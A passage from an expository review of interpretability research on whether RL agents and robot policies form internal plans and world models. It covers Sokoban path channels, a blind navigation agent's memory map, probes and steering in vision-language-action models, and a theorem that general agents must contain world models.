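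An agent is easy to steer in levels built around two ready-made routes. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tried to redirect their agent at arbitrary moments in a standard set of hard levels, using a more precise intervention that also reset the scores of the competing classes. The agent followed the new arrow in 49.3% of cases when the arrow was for a box and 7.1% when it was for the agent's own path. Many failures came from arrows that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

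The box arrows therefore guide action in ordinary play, but the arrows for the agent's own path guide it much less than the first experiments suggest. This is partly because, while the agent is pushing a box, the box's route already determines where the agent has to walk. When the researchers stopped intervening in favour of a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one. We would expect this of a planner, but it makes the effect of any one arrow harder to measure.

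### What the agent does with extra time

If the arrows are a plan that the agent is still building, they should improve when it has more time. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted what the agent would later do steadily better, and it solved more of the medium and hard levels. The size of the gain depends on the network. After standing still for five steps, a version with nine layers and one tick per step solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, while a version with one layer and nine ticks per step solved only 0.8% more.

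Six thinking steps raised the success rate of Taufeeque and colleagues' network on medium-difficulty levels by a net 4.7 percentage points. The network solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps, but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them.

A more specific test used levels with a corridor that the agent could block with its first push. The agent could discover the problem only by tracing a path back from the far end, so longer corridors should take more time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps at 10 squares, and three at 14. A reflex triggered by how the corridor entrance looks would not obviously need more steps for a longer corridor.

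The agent also gains thinking time without anyone forcing it to wait. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level, even though each step loses it points. When these walks began, its arrows had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, and they improved faster during the walks. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained agents that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking, those agents stood still more but stalled about as much overall.

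Bush and colleagues also examined copies of their agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose arrows were easiest to read also gained most from thinking steps. This fits the planning account, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation adds little to the evidence from the interventions.

### Plans in altered levels

The arrows still connected boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes instead of the usual four, and even in levels with no agent, where nothing could move. In some of the levels without an agent, the arrows formed a plan and then faded many steps later, which Bush and colleagues could not explain.

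They also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a different route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of five examples. In the other two, the agent kept its longer route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for improvements.

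These are a few hand-built levels, chosen to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the agent revises a plan. The difference between the two cases is still informative, because an agent that compared the lengths of all available routes would respond to both. Adding a wall blocks the existing route, while removing one leaves the route usable but longer than necessary.

### How the network draws a path

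Probes can show that there are arrows but don't explain where they come from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the DRC network from the 2024 study. They could read the plan without a probe, because individual channels correspond to directions. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. Of the network's 96 channels, they classified 59 as *path channels*: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Another 16 mark objects or pick out the next move, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

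To check this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing this memory in the path channels cut the number of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The path channels outnumber the others, but erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still cut the number solved by 41.3%.

Short-term channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and long-term channels hold later ones. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, which is a problem for a plan drawn as arrows on a board. The agent solves this by keeping the second crossing in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moving it to a short-term channel.

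The arrows spread through *plan extension kernels*. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a layer applies around every square. Suppose a box in column 2 has to reach a target in column 6 along an open row, which takes a push to the right from each of columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In simplified form, the network proceeds as follows:

1. The first layers detect the box and the target, and activate the "right" channel at column 2 and at column 5, the last square before the target.
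2. A forward kernel copies activation one square to the right, so column 2 activates column 3.
3. A backward kernel copies activation one square to the left, so column 5 activates column 4.
4. The two halves meet, and the path is complete.

The forward kernel works because pushing a box to the right moves it one column to the right, so its weights encode a rule of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model (a model of how actions change the state), although nobody trained the network to predict anything about the next board.

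Other kernels pass activation from one direction to another so that a path can turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. At walls and other obstacles, the network puts negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels spread these values back along the path just as they spread positive ones. This erases the last few arrows and lets another branch grow, which is a form of backtracking.

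In one large level, a path that started from the target reached a dead end, shrank back to an earlier junction and then took the other branch. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path didn't shrink, and the route went straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when an arrow had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It kept the arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

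One of those functions is to choose between routes. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Removing the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active in a test level.

The researchers found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, and similar competition between directions in most of them. This makes it unlikely that the first network was a fluke. With a new output stage that accepts larger boards, the original network solved zigzag levels of up to 15×15 squares, but its arrows faded on longer routes. The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to fix this. They multiplied the weights that maintain and spread the arrows by 1.2, which let the network solve levels of up to 25×25.

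### Whether the arrows are about the board

Agent approach direction and box push direction are odd examples of concepts of the environment, because they are defined in terms of the agent's own future actions. Someone could accept every probe result and still say that the researchers had found the agent's intentions but nothing about walls or boxes. Sokoban also has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes its top-rated move, so the current board and the agent's memory determine all its future moves. Some relationship between its activations and those moves is therefore guaranteed.

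Two results answer parts of this objection. In the interventions, redrawing the arrows sent the agent along the new route, which would not happen if they were only a by-product of whatever determines its behaviour. The arrows also appear in levels without an agent, where they can't be correct predictions of behaviour because nobody will push a box. They are better described as marking where a box could go to reach a target. The kernels produce these marks by spreading the arrows according to how boxes move and stopping them where boxes can't go.

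This still doesn't give the network a full concept of a wall. The raw input already marks every wall, and the network has learned how walls affect routes. Nothing in the mechanism suggests that the network can use this information for anything except drawing paths.

### What the design supplies

A second objection is that the designers built in some of the plan's structure. They gave every square of the board its own place in memory and made the network apply the same weights everywhere, so it is unsurprising that the plan is laid out like the board, or that "right" works the same way in one corner as in another. The generality constraint requires reusable parts, but here the architecture guarantees much of the reuse.

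Training, rather than the design of Guez and colleagues' architecture, assigned channels to directions, made the "right" kernel shift activation to the right, and put negative values at walls. The architecture would still run with kernels that did none of this.

We don't know whether an agent without a board-shaped memory would learn anything similar. Bush and colleagues found the same two concepts in a residual network with no memory between steps, and could steer it too, but its layers also preserve the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or an ordinary recurrent network might learn a different algorithm, and that even the same architecture might produce different results on other games.

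### Planning or heuristics

Critics can also say that the agent relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and doesn't really plan. The evidence is strongly against this if "heuristics" means a large stock of reflexes linking board patterns to moves. Researchers can redraw the agent's intermediate route, which a reflex would not have. A stock of reflexes also would not explain why one set of kernels extends paths of many shapes on boards larger than any in training.

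The objection is harder to dismiss if it means that the agent doesn't compare plans by their value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. The number of thinking steps the network needed for a level was also only weakly related to the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed. The 2025 study weakens that conclusion somewhat, because it shows competing routes active at the same time and a mechanism that selects the stronger one.

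However, a route's strength is a poor measure of its value. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, but when they left that route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The agent usually takes short routes because arrows spread about one square at a time, so a short route tends to connect first. In normal play, this gives much the same result as comparing lengths, but the network doesn't seem to represent length.

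By Bush and colleagues' definition, the agent clearly forms plans and acts on them. It meets the evaluation condition only in a limited way, since it detects and abandons blocked routes but doesn't compare the routes that work. Whether to call this planning by heuristics or with a crude evaluation is mostly a question of terminology. Chess programs also use rules of thumb to decide which lines to search.

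The known mechanism doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. In one level, two boxes have the same nearest target. The agent pushes the first box onto it, moves that box off to make room for the second, and repeats the exchange indefinitely. Each route is possible on its own, but the agent never settles on a plan for both boxes.

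## Maps, rules and physical quantities in larger environments

The Sokoban agent sees its whole board at every step, but most environments are too large for that. A robot in a house sees part of one room, and a character in a survival game sees a small part of a much bigger world. Researchers have looked inside such agents for maps, rules about what leads to reward, and physical quantities such as the height of a mug. They can rarely trace a mechanism from input to action as they did in Sokoban, so their conclusions depend more on experimental controls.

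### A map in the memory of a blind agent

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent without vision to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° either way or stop, and it earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal. Its memory was an ordinary recurrent network with no spatial layout.

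In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. It scored 62.9% for path efficiency, where always taking the shortest path would score 100%. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scores 46%, even when told which way to turn at each wall. When Wijmans and colleagues cut the agent's memory to a single step, it almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

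The agent had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on its memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision. Random guessing would score 50%, but that is a weak baseline because collisions are easy to detect from the input. The agent tries to move forward and its position barely changes. A small network given the last action and the last two positions could probably match the probe's accuracy.

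The evidence for a map comes mainly from a memory transplant. After one blind agent had walked from a start to a target, Wijmans and colleagues gave its memory to a second blind agent, which then had to make the same trip. The second agent did far better than without the transplant, both on the original trip and on the way back, and it skipped detours that the first agent had made. The researchers could also decode a floor plan from the memory, showing where an agent could walk.

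The shortcuts suggest a map, because a plain record of past moves would have reproduced the detours. But Wijmans and colleagues also found that the memory drops detours and keeps mostly what matters for reaching the goal. A stored route with the dead ends removed would explain some of the shortcuts, and an agent could also follow it backwards. Sending the second agent to a third place in the house would better distinguish a map from such a route. The decoded floor plan favours a map, although a probe alone can't show that the agent uses it.

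Language-model agents also seem to keep selective maps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the contents of grid worlds from a language-model agent's activations. On 11×11 grids, a small-network probe identified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The probes usually found the agent and the goal but spread them over neighbouring cells, and they were worse at finding walls.

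Other researchers have disrupted the internal activity of navigation agents. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found that agents with vision encode which locations they can reach and whether the target is visible, and that masking critical individual neurons dramatically changed their behaviour. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in mazes with only sparse rewards and found that disturbing the most informative dimensions of its activity sharply worsened its navigation. These results show that the agents depend on this activity. There would be better evidence of what it represents if changing it sent an agent to a particular wrong place, much as redrawn arrows sent the Sokoban agent along a chosen route.

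### Position in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a survival game called ForageWorld. The game takes place on a 96×96 grid, but the agent sees only a 9×11 window. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Eating temporarily uses up the food in an area, so the agent must leave and come back later. Each episode has a new layout. The agent is model-free and has a recurrent memory of 512 units.

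Trained agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point, then returned to food patches by direct routes. In 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, they favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. Agents without a memory often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict an agent's past and future positions from its current hidden state. They trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. For positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, the decoders beat a baseline derived from the agent's average movement. They worked for positions relative to the starting point, but not relative to the agent's own body. A single decoder also worked across many arenas.

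This carry-over is only limited evidence that the agent maps each arena. All arenas have the same size and orientation, and the agent always starts in the centre, so a decoder can transfer if the agent uses the same coordinates everywhere. Coordinates are useful for navigation, but a map would also have to mark the lakes and the food. The researchers could not record the exact locations of lakes, trees and rocks, which limited what they could find out about landmarks.

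Besides training the network to earn reward, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained it to output its position relative to the start, using an extra training term that penalized errors. When they removed this term, decoding fell to chance. The representation of the agent's current position is therefore not emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because the network was trained to report that position.

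Nobody trained the network to output its future position, so that result looks more like evidence of planning. However, anyone who knew where an agent was and how such agents usually move could roughly predict where it would be 50 steps later. The researchers did not test whether changing the encoded position would make the agent walk to the wrong place. Removing the extra training term hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that the information is useful over long distances.

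The blind agent received its position as an input, and the ForageWorld agent learned to track its position from a separate training signal, so neither study shows an agent learning to do this from reward alone. The blind agent did learn from reward alone to remember where it could walk.

### A diamond and the means to collect it

An agent in a large world also has to learn which things are useful and when. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for such rules in an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent is model-free and has no memory. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe.

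Naderi and colleagues tested the agent's value function, which predicts future reward. Their counterfactual method has four steps:

1. Choose states from recorded play, such as the moment before the agent collects a diamond.
2. Make copies of each state that differ only in the feature of interest. For the diamond, there are four versions, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe.
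3. Use the rules of the game to decide which version should have the highest value.
4. Run the trained value function on every version without changing its weights, and count how often it gives the expected order.

| Test | Expected result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Having both is worth more than any other combination | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Having both is worth more than any other combination | 87.67% |
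| Plant | A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31% |
| Water | Visible water adds most value when health and water level are both low | 82.25% |
| Cows | Visible cows add most value when health and food level are both low | 83.24% |

A random ranking would pass the first two tests a quarter of the time. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function has learned when a diamond can be collected, and does not just associate diamonds with reward.

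The diamond test is not quite strict enough to support this conclusion. A value function that added 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe would pass, because the version with both would get the highest value, even though nothing in the function would connect the two. A stricter test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present. The tests for water and cows make this kind of comparison. A function that only added separate bonuses would fail them, because it would give water the same extra value in every condition.

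The study also found that extra items in the inventory usually lower the predicted value, which makes the simple explanation less likely for diamonds too. If a pickaxe on its own also lowers the value, separate bonuses for the two items can't explain why a diamond with a pickaxe is worth more than a diamond without one.

To measure the effect of the inventory, Naderi and colleagues took one early state and one late state from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped only their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, both states had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one. Using the inventory this way is sensible because each achievement gives a reward only once, and an agent without a memory needs another way to tell what it has already done.

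The inventory is only a rough measure of progress, though, and its effect on the value function can make a rule hard to detect. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the value function typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe. The value function might lack the rule for collecting stone, or it might contain the rule but give more weight to the inventory. The lower value may also be reasonable, since an agent without a pickaxe can usually still earn the reward for making one.

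All these results come from a single training run. In the diamond test, the agent was already facing a diamond and carrying the right pickaxe, so the test gives little evidence about diamonds further away. Where a diamond was missing, the researchers put stone, which the agent can also mine, so the replacement was not completely neutral.

The method also tests only the value function's behaviour, by changing inputs and comparing outputs, and does not examine its internal state. The value function helps to train the policy but does not select the agent's actions, and the policy might not make all the same distinctions. The two do seem consistent in one respect. The agent ended 69.0% of episodes by walking into lava, which loses no points, whereas gradually losing health does. The predicted value was negative just before 71.84% of these deaths. A penalty of 2 points for dying stopped the behaviour.

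### Changes in a robot's view

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Linear probes can read the robot's current state from several such models. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), probes for the robot's position had R² values between 0.81 and 1.00. Probes for its actions did worse, and their scores were about a third lower on real-world data than on simulated data.

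A high score for the current state is not very informative, because the camera image already shows most of it. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, therefore looked for information about how the state would change. OpenVLA is a model with 7 billion parameters that learned by imitating demonstrations. It turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding, e. The probes had to predict the difference between the current embedding and the one K steps later:

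Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t

Predicting the later embedding itself would have been too easy, since consecutive images are almost identical.

The researchers used 400 episodes of simulated tasks to train probes on OpenVLA's activations and compare them with probes on the current embedding. The probes on activations did better for all four groups of tasks and all four values of K. For the group with the longest tasks, the best probe's R² rose from 0.09 at one step to 0.52 at 30 steps. For tasks that varied the objects, it rose from 0.18 to 0.67. All 123 probes with a positive R² beat versions trained on shuffled labels.

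However, the comparison favoured the activations. The researchers took the best result from several layers and included probes that received both the activations and the embedding. These combined probes, which had all the baseline's information and more, gave the best result in every group at 10 and 30 steps.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model, but their results also fit a simpler explanation. The probes predict what happens when the robot does what it normally does, so the activations might only contain the next part of a familiar movement. A world model should also carry information about what would happen if the robot did something else. The researchers averaged the activations over all parts of the image, so they could not run interventions.

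### Probes that depend on the action

In a language model, a property such as the language of a sentence stays fixed while researchers measure it. A robot's representation influences its action, the action changes the physical state, and the new state produces a new representation. A mug's current height does not determine its height a second from now, because the robot might lift it, drop it or leave it alone. A static probe, which has one fixed set of weights, predicts the same later height in all three cases.

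Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a probe whose weights depend on the action. A quantity ψ, such as the mug's height, has an action-conditioned linear probe if

ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ_ψ(u)⟩

Here x is the physical state, u is a sequence of actions, and F_u(x) is the state after those actions. The representation λ(x) is a list of numbers, and γ_ψ(u) is a list of weights that depends on the actions but not on the state. The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

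One of the paper's examples is a simple vehicle with sideways position p and a small heading angle θ. Its representation can be the list (p, θ, 1). The probe uses this same list to predict the sideways position after either of two movements, with weights (1, 1, 0) for driving 1 metre straight ahead and (1, −1, 0) for reversing 1 metre. If p is 0.1 metres and θ is 0.2, the probe predicts 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres after driving forward and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 metres after reversing.

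Jeong and colleagues define linear steering in a similar way. A quantity allows linear steering in state x if there is a direction λ_ψ(x) such that replacing λ(x) with

λ(x) + αλ_ψ(x)

makes the policy choose actions whose expected outcome, measured by ψ, never falls as α increases. The best direction can differ from state to state, because the same change in movement can have different effects. Moving the gripper up, for instance, raises a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

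The paper also proves that suitable representations exist for a broad class of physical systems, under some technical conditions. For these systems, action-conditioned linear probes can predict several chosen quantities as accurately as we like from a single finite list of numbers. The proof constructs this list from the system's equations, and the list might have to be very long. The proof does not show that any trained network has such a representation. A second theorem guarantees linear steering, but only for an exact probe and an idealised kind of policy.

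### Two mugs and two plates

The evidence about trained networks comes from a separate experiment on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight movements at a time. Jeong and colleagues used one simulated task, in which the robot must put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. They stopped the simulation at 404 moments and, from each, tried the robot's own sequence of movements and 31 variations on it. The table gives the R² on new episodes.

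| Quantity | Current value | Value after the movements: static probe | Adding a change predicted without the movements | Adding a change predicted with the movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.956 | 0.636 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.965 | 0.620 | 0.921 | 0.959 |
| White mug, horizontal position | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.753 | 0.767 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, horizontal position | 0.580 | 0.453 | 0.565 | 0.593 |

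The static probe reads the current height of each mug well but is much worse at predicting its height after the movements. The action-conditioned probe recovers most of the lost accuracy, but for the two heights, about nine-tenths of the improvement doesn't require information about the movements. The policy computes its own movements from the representation, and the other movement sequences were variations on them, so the representation already indicates roughly what the robot is about to do.

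Predictions of the change alone are better evidence that the representation relates actions to their effects. Jeong and colleagues compared the action-conditioned probe with one that assumed a given sequence of movements has the same effect in every state. For the mugs, the R² was between 0.90 and 0.98 for the action-conditioned probe and between 0.80 and 0.95 for the other. Replacing the linear probes with neural networks improved the predictions very little. All these probes used the model's representation, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe could do with the camera images.

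To steer the policy, the researchers pushed the activations of the last layer, which a small network called the action head turns into movements. They calculated the direction of the push from the action-conditioned probe and the action head together. Reversing the push changed the white mug's height by a median of 12.9 mm, the same as with a direction calculated from the simulator. Using the probe without the action head gave only 2.1 mm. The static probe's direction moved the mug 2.2 mm the wrong way, so being able to read a quantity was not enough to control it. Across seven quantities, the full method worked as intended in 138 of 140 states.

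Steering had larger effects in longer runs. After 2.4 seconds, the robot's gripper was normally 11.8 cm from the white mug. Steering towards the mug reduced this to 9 cm, while steering away increased it to 20 cm. Steering towards the other mug brought the gripper somewhat closer to it, but the robot still went for the white mug first.

These results don't establish that the policy uses predictions about the mugs to choose the robot's movements. The action head turns the last layer directly into movements, so changing that layer is almost the same as choosing different movements. Successful steering shows that the probe correctly captures what those movements do to a mug, but the policy might still have chosen its original movements by imitation, without predicting their effects. Jeong and colleagues describe the experiment, which covers one model and one task, as a proof of concept.

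### Whether the instruction matters

If a robot has a concept of the left plate, the word "left" in its instruction should affect where it puts a mug. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by changing only the wording of their instructions. The tests used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and five kinds of change: synonyms, more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, objects that were not in the scene, and no instruction at all.

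For each change in wording, they used activation patching, and a faster approximation of it, to estimate how much each layer's response to the change affected the predicted movement. They also measured how similar the activations were before and after the change. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but much less to rephrasing or to instructions that named an absent object. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing the noun with a synonym, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model uses the noun to choose which object to pick up.

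In GR00T, the size of a change in the activations was a poor guide to its effect on the predicted movement. Reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the movement but left the activations relatively similar. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that this is because words like "left" and "right" occur in similar contexts, so the model gives them similar embeddings. They did not clearly find the same mismatch in π0.5. The fast approximation was unreliable for π0.5, where its correlation with exact patching was only 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T.

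A real effect on the predicted movement may not change what the robot achieves. Wulff and Cangelosi discuss a 2026 study by Grant and colleagues, which found that robot policies of this kind behaved almost normally without an instruction if they received the right visual activations. Both findings can be true because the wording can alter the computation while the scene still largely determines the task, especially in a benchmark with short instructions and few layouts.

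Wulff and Cangelosi measured all effects against the original demonstration, which limits what they can conclude about understanding. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a robot that understands it should depart from the demonstration, but a confused robot would too. Letting the robot carry out the new instruction would distinguish the two cases, which Wulff and Cangelosi suggest as future work.

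A policy that relies on vision may still rely on the wrong objects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blurred random parts of the camera image and measured how much the predicted action changed. They then calculated what share of the most influential regions belonged to irrelevant things such as the background, and found that this share predicted how well policies performed in new conditions. In a cup-stacking task, for example, failed attempts depended more on background, texture and shadows, while successful ones depended more on the cups and the robot's arm. The method can show that an action depends on the part of the image containing a cup, but not whether the policy represents it as a cup.

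## World models as a requirement of general competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. Unlike experiments, which show what particular trained agents have learned, the proof applies to any such agent, including ones nobody has built yet. The result seems to contradict a well-known view in robotics that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a representation of the world.

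### The world as its own best model

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked in ordinary offices without supervision. Each robot ran many simple loops side by side that linked perception directly to action, with no central system that built up a description of the office and planned with it. Brooks held that the world is its own best model. A robot can look to see whether a chair is in its way, and what it sees is always current.

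Critics often read Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* as a rejection of all representation. Brooks objected to that reading in a later paper, which is quoted in a 2020 history with the same title. He was rejecting only traditional AI's assumption that a system needs an objective model of the world that tracks individual things over time and matches them one to one.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) expresses the opposite view, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats the theorem as the classical statement of this view. Richens and colleagues reply that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count those fixed responses as a model,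 even if the regulator does the same thing in every state.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). They define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities whose errors stay within a known limit. Such a model has to cover what actions do, whereas the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg covered only how things are now. The environment must also meet three conditions:

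- The agent always sees the complete state.
- The probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other.

The last condition already excludes Sokoban, where a box in a corner stays there, and chess, where captured pieces don't come back.

The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also require a certain action there. A longer goal is a sequence of up to n simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, with n = 3, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the two rooms in the opposite order before returning.

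The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal with up to n parts.

Given such an agent, someone who sees only its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

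|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10 if the agent is perfect on goals with n = 51 parts, and at most 0.05 if n = 201. If the agent has a failure rate of δ = 0.5, the limit at n = 51 rises to 0.14. Even with δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.10 if the agent keeps to that failure rate on goals with 501 parts.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For a perfect agent with n = 51 and an event with a probability of 0.01, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.02. That is twice the probability itself, so the agent might never have learned that the event can happen.

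### Reading a probability from the first move

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve, and looks at which one it pursues. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stands in front of a raised doorsill, and driving forward takes it into the hall with probability 0.5. Its owner offers it two ways to succeed:

1. Turn left first. Then try the sill 25 times, returning after each attempt, and cross it at most k times.
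2. Turn right first. Then try the sill 25 times in the same way, and cross it more than k times.

Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, reaching the sill and what happens next. The first turn adds one more, which brings the total to 51. The robot has no deadline and can always find its way back, so its chance of success depends only on how often it crosses the sill.

| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k crossings | Best first move |
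|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | Right |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Left |

The owner raises k from 0 and notes the value at which the robot first turns left. A perfect robot first turns left at k = 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, with an error well within the guaranteed 0.10. A robot with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse option as long as that option's chance of success is at least half that of the better one, so it could first turn left anywhere from k = 11 to 14, giving an estimate between 0.44 and 0.56.

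The owner can repeat this for every state, action and outcome without inspecting the robot's internals or watching it attempt the sill, since only the first turn matters. The procedure requires an agent that accepts goals in this form. The Sokoban and Crafter agents each had one fixed task, so the procedure could not be used on them.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The limit on the error disappears when n = 1, meaning that the agent's goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues showed that this is a fact about such agents and not a weakness of the proof. They proved that one cannot derive a limit on any transition probability from the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one.

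An agent with immediate goals only has to know which action is best. If driving forward is the most likely way to get into the hall, a robot should drive forward, whether that works 90% of the time or 20%. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the agent's behaviour is consistent with any probability of success from 0 to 1. The agent's choices may still show how the actions rank, for instance that driving forward is at least as good as turning, but that isn't enough to simulate the environment.

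The result is largely compatible with Brooks's view. A robot that avoids chairs and follows walls responds to what is in front of it, and the theorem does not imply that it needs a model. A model becomes necessary for long goals because the agent has to compare whole courses of action, and these comparisons depend on how large the probabilities are.

### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with 10 agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

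| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The procedure can't recover what an agent hasn't learned, so longer goals hardly helped with the least-trained agents, which had tried each combination of state and action only about five times on average.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a low average failure rate over a suitable set of test goals is enough.

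However, the agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising prediction that an agent trained without a model would also contain one.

### New goals and new environments

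In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that face changes in their environment instead of new goals. They showed that an agent able to adapt to enough of these changes must have learned a causal model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose an open door causes a draught. To plan for new goals, an agent needs to know only which actions tend to be followed by an open door and a draught together, not which of the two causes the other. But if the environment changes because someone switches on a fan, an agent that believes draughts open doors might wrongly expect the door to open.

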